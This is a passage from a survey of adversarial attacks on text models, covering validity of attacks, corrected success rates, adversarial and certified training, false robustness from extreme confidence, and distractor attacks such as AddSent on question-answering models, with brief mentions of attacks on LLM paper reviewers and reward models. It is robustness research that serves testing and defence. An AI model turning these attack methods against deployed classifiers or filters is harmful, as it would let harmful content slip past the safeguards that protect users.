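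This argument doesn't justify the attacks that Morris and Hauser criticized. Chen and colleagues give less weight to small edits and good grammar, but they still rank preserving the message among an attacker's first priorities. They also concede that their reported success rates would be lower if only valid texts counted. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) illustrates the point with two rewrites of the threat "I want to kill you". "I would love to send you to heaven today" is still a threat in quite different words, while "I want to play basketball" would pass the filter but is no longer a threat.

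The right test of validity therefore depends on why someone wants the success rate. For security, the altered message must still work on its intended reader. An insult can be ungrammatical and still offend, but a phishing email may fail if it arouses suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers suspected a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

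To test whether a classifier responds to meaning as a reader does, a researcher needs an altered text that readers find clear and would give the same label as the original. BERT's failure on a sentence about a wassailer is weak evidence about its understanding, because people would struggle with the sentence too. The insult with a space in it is a fair test of a content filter, but it mostly shows how the classifier handles odd spelling.

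### Later checks of validity

Some recent work still relies on automatic scores. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks LLMs that review scientific papers, treats a score above 0.98 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity, as evidence that TextFooler and BERT-Attack preserved the meaning. Such scores can be misleading. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports an attack that did well on automatic measures, but human evaluators judged that only 7% of the sampled texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed in meaning and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts targeted an adversarially trained classifier, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic edits.

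People also find it hard to write valid examples. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words by hand until the classifier's prediction changed. Independent judges found that only 58% of the successful texts had kept their sentiment, probably partly because the words that most influence a classifier often influence readers too.

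Because human judgements are slow and expensive, researchers have also used LLMs to judge adversarial examples. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 alongside human evaluators. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, developed a method for evaluating and improving adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the texts that LBA had used to fool BERT, and counted how often GPT-4o gave the original label. They also asked it whether it could fully understand each text.

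| | Short film reviews | News items | Yelp reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered texts given the original label | 66.2% | 87.4% | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o's accuracy on the originals | 91.5% | 89.4% | 98.4% | 93.3% |
| Altered texts rated fully understood | 38.0% | 15.5% | 32.4% | 68.0% |

Ten volunteers labelled a separate sample of LBA's texts and got similar results, with an average accuracy of 70.4% on short film reviews and 90.6% on long ones. This makes GPT-4o's overall figures plausible, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o agrees with people about individual texts.

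The check's main weakness is that the judge can be vulnerable to the same attacks as the target. Hard-label attacks succeeded in about 72% of attempts on short film reviews against a model that Guo and colleagues also call GPT-4o. If an altered text misleads both BERT and the judge but people still read it correctly, the check rejects it as invalid, even though it is a particularly good adversarial example.

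The judge can also err in the other direction by giving the original label to a text that no longer makes sense. With two labels, a guess is right half the time, so if GPT-4o read a share v of the short reviews correctly and guessed the rest, it would return the original label for v + (1 − v)/2 of them. A result of 66% would then put v at only about 32%. This assumption is extreme, but GPT-4o's low score for understanding these texts makes some guessing likely.

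### Correcting the success rate

Once a tester knows what share of the successes is valid, the correction is simple:

corrected rate = raw ASR × share of successes that are valid

If an attack succeeds on 90 of 100 texts and 30% of those successes are valid, 27 texts have a valid adversarial example, so the corrected rate is 27%. Correcting LBA's raw rate with GPT-4o's labels lowers it from 90.7% to 60% on short film reviews, but only from 97.1% to 92% on Yelp reviews.

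The corrected rate depends on the definition of "valid". In experiments by Hauser and colleagues, TextFooler had a raw rate of 90.5% on Yelp reviews. They estimate that about 4% of its successes preserve the meaning of every word, which gives a corrected rate of under 4%. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers judged that 85.9% of texts kept their label, and using that share instead gives a corrected rate of about 78%. The second figure is rough because that study used a different classifier and a mixture of reviews, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain.

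The correction may also underestimate the true success rate, because it counts every invalid success as a failed attack. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so it doesn't go on to search for a valid change that would also fool the classifier. In the example with 90 successes, 63 are invalid. If further searching would have found valid alternatives for ten of those, the true rate would be 37%, not 27%.

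To find such alternatives, an attack has to test each candidate's validity during the search, as TFAdjusted does, so that it can reject an invalid one and continue. Automatic thresholds still reject some valid candidates and accept some invalid ones. People can instead judge the successful attacks, and the tester can resume the attack on each text whose altered version they reject. This is more accurate but more expensive.

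## Does a lower success rate show that a model is more robust?

An attack can fail because no allowed change would fool the classifier, or because such a change exists and the search missed it. The attack success rate counts both as failures, but the classifier is robust only in the first case. The difference matters most for classifiers trained to resist attacks, because the training may have removed their adversarial examples or only made them harder for a particular search to find.

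### Training on altered texts

The most direct way to harden a classifier is to attack it during training and add the adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Papers introducing new attacks often showed that such training made models resist the same attack. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) call that result hardly surprising and test whether the benefit extends to other attacks.

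Their method, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the average over the training texts of

L(x, y; θ) + α L(x′, y; θ)

where x is a text with the correct label y, x′ is an adversarial example made from x, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Yoo and Qi set the weight α to 1.

Generating the adversarial examples takes most of the effort. To save time, A2T ranks all the words with a single gradient calculation instead of one query per word, and it uses a smaller model to check similarity of meaning. A2T took about 100 minutes to attack 1,000 long film reviews, while TextFooler took 288. Yoo and Qi trained each model for one pass through the ordinary texts and then three passes that included adversarial examples. Before each of these three passes, they generated new examples equal in number to 20% of the training set.

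The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after this training, based on 1,000 test texts per dataset.

| Attack | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews | Textual entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
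| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Yoo and Qi emphasize that success rates fell in nearly all their comparisons with attacks from the literature, but many of the falls were small. Except on the long reviews, the rates for TextFooler, BAE and PWWS changed by at most about five percentage points, and several of these changes could be due to chance. Testing the entailment model only with A2T's own attack would have shown a drop in success rate from 53% to 16%, although TextFooler still succeeded against that model in 92% of attempts.

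Adversarial training can also raise an attack's success rate. In a variant of A2T, BERT generated the replacement words. Training on the resulting examples raised TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews from 55.9% to 67.7%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered texts in all four datasets, whereas ordinary A2T slightly improved it in three of them. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's replacements often changed the meaning entirely. If so, the model was learning from texts with the wrong label.

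Old adversarial examples are a much easier test than a new attack. The A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94% of the long reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, but when TextFooler attacked the trained model itself, it succeeded in 66% of attempts. The training had fixed most of the weaknesses that TextFooler found the first time but left many others.

Meng and colleagues trained models using an attack fast enough to generate new adversarial examples for every batch of texts. On news items, this training reduced TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 87.6% to 25.1% and PWWS's from 63.6% to 26.1%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. On long film reviews, TextFooler's rate fell only from 99.0% to 75.3%.

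They also tried contrastive learning before the main training. This teaches the model, without any labels, to give a text and its altered version similar vectors, and to give different texts dissimilar ones. For a text with vector z and an altered version with vector z′, the loss is

−log [ exp(z · z′ / τ) / Σ exp(z · z_k / τ) ]

where the sum runs over z′ and the vectors of many other texts, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. Contrastive learning alone reduced TextFooler's success rate on news items to 80.7%. Adding it to adversarial training reduced the rate from 25.1% to 23.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from adversarial training.

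### Training on perturbed word vectors

It is much faster to perturb the vectors that represent the words than to search for substitutes, because a vector can change by any amount and a gradient gives the direction that raises the loss fastest. Let v(x) be the sequence of word vectors for a text and r a perturbation of them. The objective is then

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(v(x) + r, y; θ) ]

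The inner maximization finds the perturbation of length at most ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the model to reduce the loss under that perturbation. According to *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021), Miyato and colleagues first applied this kind of training to text classification in 2017.

The usual way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

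r ← Π( r + η g / ‖g‖ )

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to r, and η is the step size. The projection Π shortens r to length ε if the step has made it longer than that. Suppose r is (0.6, 0), the gradient points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and both η and ε are 1. The step leads to (1.2, 0.8), which has a length of about 1.44, and the projection scales it back to about (0.83, 0.55).

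Virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that changes the model's prediction the most, whatever the correct label is. It minimizes

L(v(x), y; θ) + β × max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(· | v(x)) ‖ p(· | v(x) + r) )

where p gives the class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The second term doesn't contain y, so developers can also train on unlabelled texts.

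An input-gradient penalty avoids the search altogether by minimizing

L(v(x), y; θ) + λ ‖∇L‖²

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors. It is closely related to adversarial training, because for a small ε the worst loss within the ball is approximately L + ε‖∇L‖. Both methods therefore reward a model whose loss changes slowly around each training text. The approximation says little about larger changes, and replacing a word with a synonym may move its vector a long way.

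A ball of radius ε also poorly describes what an attacker can do, because most points in it don't correspond to any word and some synonyms lie outside it. Dong and colleagues found that an LSTM trained with such a ball was only 11.7% accurate on long film reviews after a PWWS attack, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary LSTM.

Their own method lets each word's vector move within the convex hull of its synonyms' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights. A penalty steers the search toward putting most of the weight on a single synonym, which keeps the perturbation close to a real substitution. With this training, the LSTM's accuracy was 77.1% under the PWWS attack and 79.0% under the genetic attack.

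The defence did far worse in a later test. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, applied it to DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and attacked the model with TextFooler on short film reviews. The defended model's accuracy after the attack was 15.1%, slightly below the 17.8% of an undefended DeBERTa. The different model and reviews may explain part of the contrast, but the attacks also differed. Dong and colleagues limit the attacker to the synonym lists that the defence uses in training, while TextFooler finds replacements in its own way.

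### What a failed attack leaves open

Robust accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. An attack tries only some of those changes, so the after-attack accuracy can't be lower than the robust accuracy if all the attack's successes are valid. It is therefore an upper bound. A proof that no allowed change alters the prediction is called a certificate, and the share of texts that a classifier gets right and for which someone has such a proof is a lower bound:

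certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ after-attack accuracy

Take the review "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden" again, and suppose that the only allowed changes are "drab" for "dull" and "stiff" for "wooden". A different classifier from the one in the earlier example might give these scores for negative:

| | wooden | stiff |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| drab | 0.92 | 0.40 |

TextFooler keeps a replacement only if it lowers the score or flips the label. "Drab" raises the score to 0.92 and "stiff" raises it to 0.93, so TextFooler rejects both and fails. Both replacements together would flip the label to positive. This text still counts as a success in the after-attack accuracy, although the classifier is not robust on it.

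Checking all four versions would answer the question here, but most texts have too many versions to check. Where complete checks are feasible, they can find weaknesses that an attack misses. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) tested adversarially trained models with exhaustive checks of synonym and character changes and found weaknesses. Models trained for verification had the highest accuracy under these checks on both datasets, one of film reviews and one of news.

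### Certificates

Interval bound propagation can certify a text without checking every version. As *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes, it starts with the range of values each network input can take under the allowed substitutions, then calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case within the final ranges, no allowed substitution can change the prediction.

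The ranges can be too wide because the method treats each unit separately. Suppose a small network has two hidden units, and the margin of the correct label over the wrong one equals unit 1 − unit 2 − 1. A positive margin means the answer is correct.

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| drab | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| boring | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The margin is 1 for every allowed word, so the prediction is completely robust. Interval bounds record only that unit 1 lies between 2 and 4 and unit 2 between 0 and 2. The lowest margin within these bounds is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which would be an error, so they can't certify the text. No allowed word makes both units equal 2, but the intervals can't rule this out because they bound each unit separately.

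On a whole test set, weak attacks and loose bounds leave the robust accuracy uncertain. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 texts right, an attack fools it on 30 of them and a certificate proves that 40 others are robust, the robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. The success rate of a perfect attack would be between 33% and 56%. The 20 undecided texts could all be robust but uncertified, like the one with "boring", or all have adversarial examples that the attack missed, like the one with "drab" and "stiff".

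Developers can narrow the gap from below by training the network to keep its worst-case loss under the interval bounds low, which also makes the bounds much tighter. This is difficult for a model as deep as BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from interval bounds on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method achieved certified robustness of 76.45% on long film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews.

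The gap can also be measured as a distance for each text. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines the maximal safe radius as the largest distance that the word vectors can move, in any direction, without changing the prediction. Calculating it exactly is impractical for real networks, so La Malfa and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds. They search for substitutions that flip the label, and the distance to any of these is an upper bound. They get a lower bound by enclosing the network's possible outputs between linear functions.

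In their illustration, a review contains the word "strange". Replacing it with "odd" is certainly safe because "odd" is within the lower bound. "Timeless" lies between the two bounds, so it might or might not change the prediction. For some long film reviews, the lower bound was large enough to prove that no single-word substitution would flip the label. But the region they check also includes points that don't correspond to any sensible text, so a small safe radius doesn't show that an attacker could find a usable substitution.

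A certificate covers only the changes it specifies, so a proof about synonyms doesn't cover typing errors or an added sentence. If the synonym list contains words that change the correct label, the certificate may guarantee that the classifier will give a wrong answer.

### False robustness from extreme confidence

Most attacks that use class scores depend on small changes in those scores. Raina and colleagues show that a classifier can deprive them of this signal without changing a single prediction. A classifier calculates an unscaled score l for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

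p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. Changing it doesn't affect which label has the highest probability, but a low temperature pushes that probability towards 1.

In TextFooler's original worked example, replacing "dull" with "drab" lowered the probability of the negative label from 0.90 to 0.66, so TextFooler kept the change and continued from there. At a temperature of 0.01, both probabilities would be so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds both to 1. TextFooler would measure no improvement and discard "drab". It could still succeed if a single replacement flipped the label, but it could no longer identify replacements that each help a little and combine them.

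Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa on short film reviews. They also tested Danskin Descent Direction (DDi), an adversarial training method that had shown promise on images. DDi made DeBERTa extremely confident. The table shows accuracy after the attack.

| | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% | 31.39% |
| Same classifier, low temperature | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% | 37.71% |
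| Low temperature, attack on rescaled scores | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% | 31.39% |
| DDi training | 56.54% | 61.07% | 66.73% | 39.18% |
| DDi training, attack on rescaled scores | 18.36% | 23.08% | 22.89% | 31.80% |

The classifiers in the first two rows give the same answer to every possible text, so their robust accuracy must be identical. But TextFooler's success rate was 80% against one and 39% against the other, a difference that comes only from how well TextFooler can search for adversarial texts in each case.

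To make the attack work again, Raina and colleagues chose the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fitted a set of labelled texts. They ran the attack on a copy of the model with this temperature, then tested the altered texts on the original model. For the DDi model, accuracy after the TextFooler attack fell from 56.54% to 18.36%, so almost all of its apparent robustness was false. The method requires access to the logits, which anyone testing their own model has.

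Developers can cause this problem by accident. Raina and colleagues traced the DDi model's confidence to a training step that normalizes gradients. Adding the same step to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised the after-attack accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%, and rescaling brought it back to 18.79%.

Gradient-based measures have a similar weakness. With two labels, the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. At very low temperatures, this factor shrinks fast enough to make the whole gradient almost zero, so a small input gradient may mean only that the model is very confident. A hard-label attack is a useful check because it ignores the scores and so would do equally well against the classifiers in the first two rows.

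Rescaling eliminated some improvements but not all of them. Raina and colleagues found that training at a high temperature forces the model to move the logits further apart, which makes the label harder to flip. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy after the TextFooler attack rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by one point. This improvement is much smaller than the false one.

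### Larger searches and different attacks

A small search can also exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts instead of classifying them: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which order the retrieved passages; and reward models, which rate LLM responses. An attack on a retriever succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage rank first.

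An appendix compares two search budgets for the attack, on both an ordinary retriever and one trained on simple character and word edits of the same kind that the attack used. The smaller search kept 8 versions of the passage at each step and tried 8 variants of each, for up to 128 steps. The larger one kept 16 versions and tried 16 variants of each, for up to 512 steps.

| | Smaller search | Larger search |
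|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retriever | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Adversarially trained retriever | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Training seemed to prevent 87% of successful attacks with the smaller search, but it prevented only 22% with the larger one. The average number of steps still rose from about 63 to 263, counting each failure as 512 steps, so it is more accurate to call the trained retriever harder to attack than to call it safe.

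These figures don't carry over directly to classifiers. In Tamber and colleagues' attacks, more steps also meant more edits, and one passage reached the top only after 407 edits had turned half of it into gibberish. That is a legitimate success against a retriever, because a garbled irrelevant passage is still irrelevant. A film review edited that heavily might have no correct label. To test a classifier with a larger search, a researcher should allow more queries but keep the limits on how much the text may change.

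Tamber and colleagues also tested whether training against one type of attack protects against others. The table gives the results for rerankers at medium training strength. In the last column, the attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score goes up.

| Trained on | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence |
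|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Perturbed word vectors (PGD) | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Combination of all four | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Training on inserted text almost eliminated successful insertions but didn't help against edits and swaps, and training on edits or swaps didn't help against insertions. For reward models, though, training on inserted text also reduced the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. Combining the training methods usually gave the broadest protection and slightly improved the rerankers' normal performance. But word swaps still succeeded against the reranker trained this way in more than nine out of ten attempts.

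### What a credible claim of robustness needs

A tester learns the most from several attacks by counting a text as robust only when all of them fail. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 texts, together they may have broken anywhere from 40 to 80, and the two separate rates don't show how many. The attacks should also differ in kind, since Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that three kinds of word swap could all miss a weakness to inserted sentences.

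An evaluation should include at least one attack adapted to the defence. For a very confident model, this means rescaling the scores or using an attack that needs only the labels. If the defence was trained on a fixed list of synonyms, the attacker should also be able to use acceptable synonyms outside that list. If the defence makes random changes before classifying a text, as Hauser and colleagues' does, the attack should query the whole system during its search.

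The tester should also keep raising the query budget, with the same constraints on the text, until the success rate stops rising. Even then, the search may miss changes that would fool the classifier. TextFooler would not find the combination of "drab" and "stiff" above with any number of queries, but a population-based search might. For a short text with few synonyms, the tester can try every combination.

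A claim of robustness should also include accuracy on unaltered texts, because some defences reduce it much more than others. A2T hardly reduced it at all. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, an earlier certified defence, had to reduce accuracy from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness. For a service that is rarely attacked, that 14-point drop could cause more errors than the attacks would have.

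## What do adversarial examples for reading comprehension show?

Synonym swaps and typos alter the words of a text. An attacker can also leave the words alone and add a distractor sentence, which resembles the question or the evidence but doesn't change the right answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) applies this kind of attack to programs that answer questions about a passage.

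Jia and Liang took their test questions from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph. One paragraph mentions that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a model called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, and BiDAF's answer changed to "Jeff Dean". The added sentence is about a different event and a jersey number, so the right answer is still Elway.

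### Adversarial F1

An answer to a SQuAD question can be partly right, so the usual score is F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one. Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

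If the model answers "quarterback John Elway", its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.8. The answer "Jeff Dean" has an F1 of 0. Papers usually multiply the average F1 by 100.

Jia and Liang define adversarial accuracy as the average score after the attack:

Adv(f) = (1/n) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Here A is the attack, which turns a paragraph p, question q and answer a into an altered example, and v is model f's F1 score on that example. The sum runs over all n test questions, including those the model got wrong before the attack. Adversarial F1 is therefore closer to after-attack accuracy than to the standard attack success rate.

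### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model is oversensitive if a harmless change flips its answer, as when invisible noise makes an image classifier label a picture of a pig as an airliner. It is overstable if it fails to distinguish inputs with different meanings. Jia and Liang give the example of "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". These sentences share most of their words but describe different events, and an overstable model treats them as equivalent.

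Jia and Liang call BiDAF's mistake about the quarterback overstability because the model failed to distinguish the added sentence from a real answer to the question, even though the two differ in several important words. The mistake can at first look like oversensitivity, since BiDAF's answer changed when it should have stayed the same.

Attacks on overstability are also easier to keep valid. A synonym attack has to preserve the meaning, while a distractor only needs words that clearly differ in meaning, and there are many of them. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the distractors that had fooled BiDAF and found only one that arguably contradicted the correct answer, because the attack had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic". Human raters judged TextFooler's substitutions much less favorably.

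### How AddSent writes a distractor

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, has four steps. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the meaning of the question. AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with nearby words in an embedding. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
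2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as people and numbers, and picked one fake answer for each. The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software didn't recognize as a known kind of name, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement. About 50 handwritten rules turn questions into statements, and one of them produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
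4. Correct the language. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence independently, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then adds each approved version to the paragraph in turn, queries the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. It leaves the example unchanged if the first step can't change any words or the workers approve no version. These unchanged examples make the models look slightly more robust than they are.

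Three other attacks differ in the distractor they use and the access to the model they need. AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random and never queries the model.

AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that lowers the expected F1 the most. Calculating the expected F1 requires the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. The search can take thousands of queries per question. The output is gibberish, so it can hardly contradict the correct answer, and Jia and Liang found no contradictions in a sample of 100.

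AddCommon works like AddAny but may not use words from the question unless they are among the common words.

| Attack | What it adds | Access to the model | Average F1, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 75.7 |
| AddSent | The most harmful approved sentence | A few queries, answers only | 31.3 |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | None | about 43 |
| AddAny | Ten words, often from the question | Thousands of queries, with probabilities | 6.7 |
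| AddCommon | Ten common words | Thousands of queries, with probabilities | 46.1 |

The gap between AddAny and AddCommon suggests that words from the question mislead these models most. The drop to 46.1 F1 under AddCommon is still large for a meaningless string of ten common words.

### What fooled the models

Jia and Liang developed their attacks on the four models in the table, which were single and combined versions of BiDAF and another system, Match-LSTM. They then ran AddSent on twelve other published models. Across all sixteen, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The twelve new models averaged about 38, only slightly higher, so the attack did not depend on quirks of the original four.

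AddSent's examples also transferred well. The single version of BiDAF scored 34.3 on examples chosen to fool it, and the single version of Match-LSTM scored 32.7 on the same examples. AddAny's word sequences were much more specific to their target. The sequences that reduced BiDAF's score to 4.8 reduced Match-LSTM's only to 58.4. AddAny produced the lowest scores, but AddSent is better evidence of a weakness the models shared.

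Jia and Liang looked for that weakness by comparing a model's successes, the questions it still answered correctly under attack, with its failures, the questions it answered correctly only before the attack. Four consecutive words of the question appeared verbatim in the original paragraph in 41.5% of the combined BiDAF model's successes and 21.0% of its failures. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes but only 11.8% of its failures.

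We would expect both patterns from a model that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question to make the distractor. A long question still shares many words with the distractor, but in a short question one change may remove most of the overlap. When a sentence in the paragraph repeats a whole phrase from the question, the distractor is unlikely to match the question better than that sentence does.

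### People and the worst of several tries

Jia and Liang gave the same task to crowdworkers and took the majority answer of three people for each version of a paragraph. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, so the distractors seem to have misled people too. Under AddOneSent it fell only to 89.2.

Most of the fall in the human score under AddSent comes from how it selects the result. AddSent scores each question by the worst answer given to up to five versions of the paragraph, and a different group of people may have answered each version. If each group has a 93% chance of answering correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.93⁵, or about 70%, even without any distractors. The observed score was higher, probably because some questions had fewer than five versions and because people tend to slip on the same difficult questions. Only 27.3%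 of people's wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four main models, which supports the selection explanation.

Any success rate that counts the worst of several tries has the same bias when the answers contain random mistakes. The models don't make such mistakes, so AddSent's result for them is a fair estimate of what an attacker with five queries could do. But AddOneSent is better for comparing models with people. Under AddOneSent, the average F1 of the sixteen models in Jia and Liang's results falls by about 29 points to 46.6, while the F1 for people falls by 3.4 points.

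### Training on distractors

Jia and Liang also tested whether a model could learn to resist the attack. Having crowdworkers edit a distractor for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the raw sentences from the first three steps. They trained BiDAF from scratch on the original examples plus copies with these sentences added.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
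|---|---|---|
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Judged by AddSent alone, the training almost solved the problem, with very little loss of accuracy on unaltered paragraphs. AddSentMod is the same attack, except that it puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. Against it, the retrained model was nearly as weak as the original. Jia and Liang conclude that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

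Training with A2T likewise helped mainly against A2T itself. But AddSentMod differs from AddSent much less than one attack method differs from another, so BiDAF had learned something even narrower.

AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answer, so it can't separate the two shortcuts. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) used a more informative set of tests: AddSent, AddSentMod, a version that moved the distractor to the start, and another that inserted it at a random position.

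### Later question-answering models

The 2017 scores are out of date, because all sixteen models are older than BERT. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues ran Jia and Liang's attacks on more than 100 models that developers had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. The distractors lowered the F1 of a large BERT model from 92.7 to 61.3, and the F1 of XLNet, a 2019 model, from 95.1 to 76.5. XLNet scored higher with distractors than the average 2017 model did without them.

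Across all these models, each extra point of ordinary F1 came with about 1.5 extra points under AddSent, so progress on SQuAD also narrowed the gap between the two scores. Ordinary scores accounted for 99% of the variation between models on new, unaltered Wikipedia passages, but only 73% under AddSent. Two models with the same SQuAD score could therefore differ considerably in how easily a distractor misled them.

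*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* found similar differences on another reading test in 2020. Its AddSent experiment reduced BERT's accuracy from 68.5% to 25.5% and that of ALBERT, a related model, from 86.0% to 69.2%.

Small models still have this weakness. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, which is about the same size as BERT. It gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of ordinary SQuAD questions and 68.9% of AddSent questions. After further training on a mixture with 20% AddSent examples, it scored 90.0% on the ordinary questions and 88.4% on AddSent.

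The model was trained and tested on the same kind of distractor, so this improvement doesn't show that it would resist other kinds. The improvement may also be overestimated. AddSent's questions come from SQuAD's development set, which Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also used to test the model on ordinary questions. Unless they kept the questions separate, the model could have seen some test questions with their answers during training. That would help explain why its accuracy on unaltered paragraphs also rose.

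A model's failure rate under AddSent is also a poor predictor of its failure rate on ordinary documents. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced the paragraphs in SQuAD with versions from Wikipedia's edit history. For sixteen fine-tuned models, including BERT, F1 fell by 1% or less on the first version of SQuAD and by about 3% at most on the answerable questions of the second. The edits that caused errors had usually changed the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in only 34.5% of the cases where a model went wrong, compared with 71.5% of those where all the models stayed right. AddSent never changes the answer sentence, so it tests a different weakness that everyday editing seldom exposes.

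### Large language models

Developers continued to use Jia and Liang's examples, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) included them in its robustness tests. But most recent work on LLMs uses longer distractors, because an LLM often has to answer from search results and other documents.

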